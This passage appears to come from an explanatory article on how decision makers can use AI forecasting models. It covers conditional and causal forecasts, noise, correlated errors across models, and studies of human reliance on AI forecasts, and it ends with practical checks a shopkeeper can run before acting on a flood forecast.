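The shopkeeper needs only one probability because she knows what the barrier does. A government deciding whether to make a vaccine compulsory doesn't know how many deaths that would prevent, so it needs two conditional forecasts, one of deaths if it adopts the policy and one of deaths if it doesn't.

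Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how models compared with an average smart person. The Institute is working on a new test.

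Noise is also a bigger problem for conditional forecasts, because the decision depends on the difference between two of them. Noise in both can easily hide the effect of a useful policy, just as it can hide a real change between Monday's forecast and Tuesday's. FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecaster, describes one remedy in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*. It has the forecaster produce both forecasts together, because forecasts from separate runs diverge.

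Even excellent conditional forecasts can mislead someone making a choice. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage. It gave 62% if the United States passed a pause on training the most advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The model gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that only a severe shock could get it through and that such a shock would also make large damages likely. It did not predict that the pause itself would cause disasters.

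A small calculation shows how a pause with no effect at all could produce these numbers. Suppose a shock has a 3% chance of happening. The chance of a disaster is 62% with a shock and 7% without one, whether or not there is a pause. A pause passes half the time after a shock and never otherwise, so it has a 1.5% chance overall. Every world with a pause has had a shock, so the chance of a disaster given a pause is 62%. Without a pause, it is

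(0.015 × 0.62 + 0.97 × 0.07) / 0.985 = 7.8%.

Someone deciding whether to pass the pause needs the answer to a causal question, which is what would happen if they chose it, with the chance of a shock unchanged. In this example the answer is the same for both choices:

0.03 × 0.62 + 0.97 × 0.07 = 8.7%.

Alexander describes a general version of this method, in which a model makes a forecast for every combination of relevant background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, too many for people to work through but practical for a model. The method works only if the list includes every fact that affects both the decision and the outcome. Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

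FutureSearch instead tells its forecaster to imagine advising the decision maker in person and to forecast the outcome of each option. It recommends this only when there is one decision maker, who supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the choice. Grant decisions often meet these conditions, but the pause doesn't. FutureSearch judges that the method works as well as a great human adviser, but it bases this on the forecaster's reasoning, which is much weaker evidence than a record of correct causal forecasts.

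Such a record is hard to build because nobody sees the outcome of the option they rejected. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what difference it makes.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts by influencing a decision. Suppose a government will intervene to prevent a strike if a published forecast puts the chance above 50%. The chance of a strike is 10% if the government intervenes and 80% if it doesn't. No single published number can be right, since any number above 50% makes the chance 10% and any other number makes it 80%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that conditional forecasts can avoid this problem, because the forecaster can publish the chance with intervention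 and the chance without it, and both can be correct.

### What people do with the forecasts

Experiments on people give mixed results. In the largest, *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. People whose assistant was built on a leading model were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no probabilities. This was true even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident and neglect base rates. One question with extreme answers strongly affected the results. Without it, the overconfident assistant improved accuracy by 29% and the other assistant by 41%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that the experiment doesn't show why the assistants helped. People may have benefited more from the facts and arguments than from the probabilities.

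How people use a model may matter too. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study with questions from Polymarket. Afterwards, Ming sorted the people who had used AI into three groups by how they had worked with it.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
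| People who used it to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone (average of four) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people who used the model to check a guess did worse than someone who always says 50%. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to support their view instead of challenging it. But participants worked in teams of three, so each group of nine may represent only a few independent cases. People who chose different styles also differed in traits such as curiosity. Weighting the three groups by size gives AI users an average score of 0.136, only slightly better than people without AI.

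People usually combine a model's forecast with their own. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates that participants in a forecasting experiment gave AI advice a weight of 0.55 to 0.65, and their final forecasts were more accurate on average. A weight of 0.55 reduces the effect of the model's errors by almost half, but the remaining error may still change a decision. If the shopkeeper starts at 5% and the model's forecast is 20%, her final estimate is 0.45 × 5% + 0.55 × 20%, or about 13%, and she still rents the barrier.

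Results from workplaces are less encouraging. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) reports that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate after they adopted AI, and examines conflicting signals and limited attention as possible reasons. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study of bakeries in which AI support improved sales forecasts and reduced waste, but also lowered sales. The bakeries may have stocked too little, which would be a poor decision despite the better forecasts if running out costs more than throwing bread away.

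Users who ask once cannot notice instability, and showing them several answers may not make them more careful. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that displaying several responses did not significantly change how trustworthy or reliable people thought the system was. In interviews, participants said that a single response made reliability hard to judge, yet some took disagreement between responses as a sign of broad knowledge. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on answers, including wrong ones, although visible inconsistencies in an explanation reduced overreliance. Neither study was about forecasts, but a forecasting agent's long, well-sourced argument could also make people rely more on its forecasts, including inaccurate ones.

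### When many people ask the same model

If 1,000 shopkeepers with a 9% flood risk each ask a noisy model once, about 400 will rent barriers. If the model instead makes the same error for all of them, they will all make the same choice. For example, if it gave 5% when the true risk was 20%, no shop would have barriers, and a single flood could ruin all of them.

Asking several agents built on the same model gives little protection. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often such agents were wrong on the same questions and found an average correlation of 0.68. Ten agents are then worth

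10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4

independent forecasters. Giving one model different personas may not help either. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), personas produced almost identical economic forecasts, with a spread roughly a hundredth of that among human forecasters.

Switching to another company's model probably helps less than users expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different providers often make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) concludes that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro act as "a single oracle with noise". It reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors on 568 Metaculus questions.

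That figure exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two people choose unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 25 points, and 40% of the events happen. Their errors would have a correlation of

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.25²) = 0.79,

although neither has read the questions. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average.

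It is unclear whether such errors have spread to human crowds. Spiro compared Metaculus forecasts from just before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, and found no detectable shift toward the models' answers. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and few forecasters would have relied on ChatGPT that early. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that their assistants made groups less accurate by reducing the diversity of forecasts.

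### Whether an imperfect forecast is better than none

*Forecasting with LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even decent forecasts would be valuable if models could make many of them quickly. In July, Astral Codex Ten paid FutureSearch $8 for a five-minute forecast of whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Hiring superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Agents now roughly match superforecasters on standard questions.

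In the flood example, suppose half of all winters have an 18% chance of a flood and half have a 2% chance, but the shopkeeper can't tell which kind is coming. Always renting costs £10,000 a year, and never renting costs the same on average. With accurate forecasts, she would rent only in the riskier winters, for an average cost of £6,000 a year. Noise of 4 points would add only about £180 to that. But if the wording pushed every forecast above 10%, she would rent every year and the forecasts would save her nothing.

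Critics of relying on these forecasts worry that the probabilities depend on the question in ways readers can't see. Karkar and Chopra conclude that models' forecasting ability depends on what people ask and how they ask it, and a bare percentage shows neither. FutureSearch put the chance that infections would halve at 7%, and another company's agent said 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. Readers could learn of the ambiguity from her range but not from either agent's single number.

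Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds that forecasting is often valuable for the thinking it requires. A scenario exercise brings experts and decision makers together to consider what might happen, and someone who only asks for a number misses that. Harford also notes that AI systems forecast interest rate decisions about as well as the market does. Market prices for such questions are available for free, so the case for cheap model forecasts is strongest where no market or expert forecast exists.

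### Checks before acting

Users can't assume that an agent's developer has tested it thoroughly. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots and found that their testing was often opportunistic and piecemeal. Many had added complexity that didn't help. But a user can do several useful checks in a few minutes.

The shopkeeper should work out her threshold and write down her own estimate before she sees a forecast, so that the forecast can't influence either. Her estimate is then independent of the model's, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. Averaging the two estimates by a fixed rule also keeps her from using the model to confirm a guess.

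She can then ask the same question five times in separate chats. If the answers have a standard deviation of 4 points, their average has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Noise alone is unlikely to push the average to 15% if the model's long-run average is at her 10% threshold, but it could easily push it to 12%.

Next she should reword the question. She can ask for the chance that the shop will not flood, remove any hint of the answer she hopes for, and specify what counts as a flood. If she also wants advice, she should state both the chance of a flood and the chance of no flood. If the answer shifts by much more than the noise, the wording matters, and she should find out why before averaging the answers.

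A second model is worth asking, but models share errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. A local flood record or an insurer's estimate is a better check because it comes from a different source. If she uses the same system regularly, she can keep a record of its forecasts and use it to recalibrate later ones.

When the effects of a choice are uncertain, the shop owner should ask about all the options in one request and read the explanation. FutureSearch's *Decision* distinguishes what choosing an option would cause from what observing it would reveal about the world. If the explanation is that shops with barriers flood more often because they stand near rivers, the forecast doesn't show how a barrier would affect her shop.

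Finally, she can ask how wrong the forecast would have to be to change her decision. A forecast of 40% would have to be off by 30 points to reach her 10% threshold, while a slight rewording of the question could push a forecast of 11% below it. If the answers stay close to 10% across wordings, models and outside records, renting and not renting have nearly the same average cost, and she can choose according to which mistake she could more easily bear.
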